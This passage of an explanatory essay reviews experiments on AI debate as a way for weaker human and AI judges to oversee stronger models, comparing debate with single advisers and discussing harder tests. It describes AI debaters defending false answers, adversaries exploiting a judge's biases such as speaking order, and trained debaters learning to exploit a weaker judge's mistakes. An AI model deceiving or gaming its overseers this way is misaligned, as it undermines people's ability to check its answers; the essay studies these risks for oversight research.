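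*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image-based reasoning, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. A debater can help by quoting a passage the judge hasn't seen, but quoting a line of a proof won't help much if the judge can see the whole proof and can't follow it.

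Two later trials tested both human and AI judges. The table shows how often judges answered correctly before and after hearing the advisers, for people in both trials and for one AI judge in the second.

| Trial | Judges | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), on COVID-19 | People | 61% to 60% | 63% to 70% |
| Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, on science and technology | People | 51% to 49% | 41% to 58% |
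| The same trial | Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model | 84% to 77% | 85% to 79% |

In the COVID-19 trial, people who already accepted the scientific consensus benefited most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 71% after a debate but fell from 63% to 56% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser could argue them out of true beliefs.

The second trial had 507 human participants in five conditions, and the debaters were copies of a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.5. People who heard a debate improved on their first answers by 16 percentage points, but they started ten points behind those who heard a single adviser. They finished nine points ahead, and with about 100 people in each condition, that gap could easily be chance. The evidence that debate improved people's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worked better than a single adviser.

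This trial is also only a partial test of a gap in reasoning ability. No text was hidden from the judges, but the questions covered obscure matters, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. The judges lacked facts that a knowledgeable debater could supply, so their improvement doesn't show that debate would help someone judge a proof she couldn't follow.

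Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate verdicts from people. The first was to accept only verdicts given with high confidence. In a sample that combined judges from two of the conditions, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. The second was to have several judges vote without discussing the question. Group accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it.

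### Debate with AI judges

Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both procedures, though its decline after debate could have been due to chance. Other AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. These models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from a debate than the human judges did.

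Agreement among AI judges can be misleading because judges in the minority may give way to the majority. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about a topic and others a false one, then had them watch a debate and discuss it in groups of three. Judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 26% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18% of the time.

Panels of seven judges from different models did better, improving from 58% to 64% during the discussion, perhaps because their mistakes were more independent.

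The main hope for debate is that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The human trials give that idea some support, but the results with AI judges suggest that whether it holds depends on the judge. The true answer may win only if the judge can recognise a good refutation.

### What would a harder test look like?

In every debate in these two trials, one debater defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. No judge faced two dishonest debaters arguing for the same false conclusion, which is the case where the theory of debate offers no protection.

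Researchers also need to know the right answers to score the judges. This makes it hard to test advisers far more capable than any human, because nobody could be sure when the advisers were right. A trial can imitate the gap in ability by using a weak judge and a question that experts have settled, but a much more capable adversary might use arguments that the experts haven't seen either.

The format may also exclude some dangerous arguments. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of about 100 words to keep people's attention, which leaves little room for the long, obscure arguments that defeated honest debaters in earlier tests. A longer debate might help the honest side by giving it time to explain, or the dishonest side by giving it more places to hide a mistake.

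An adversary could also study the judge's biases instead of the question. Carro and colleagues cite trials with an AI judge, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), as evidence that a judge may favour whichever debater speaks second. A debater who knew this could try to speak second, whether or not its position was true. Carro and colleagues therefore had both sides speak at once and swapped the order of their arguments. That removes one known bias, but an adversary may find others.

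Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained AI debaters against a weaker AI judge. The judge became more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit its mistakes. The debaters in the human trials had no such training, so those trials don't show how people would fare against an opponent who had practised on an accurate model of them.
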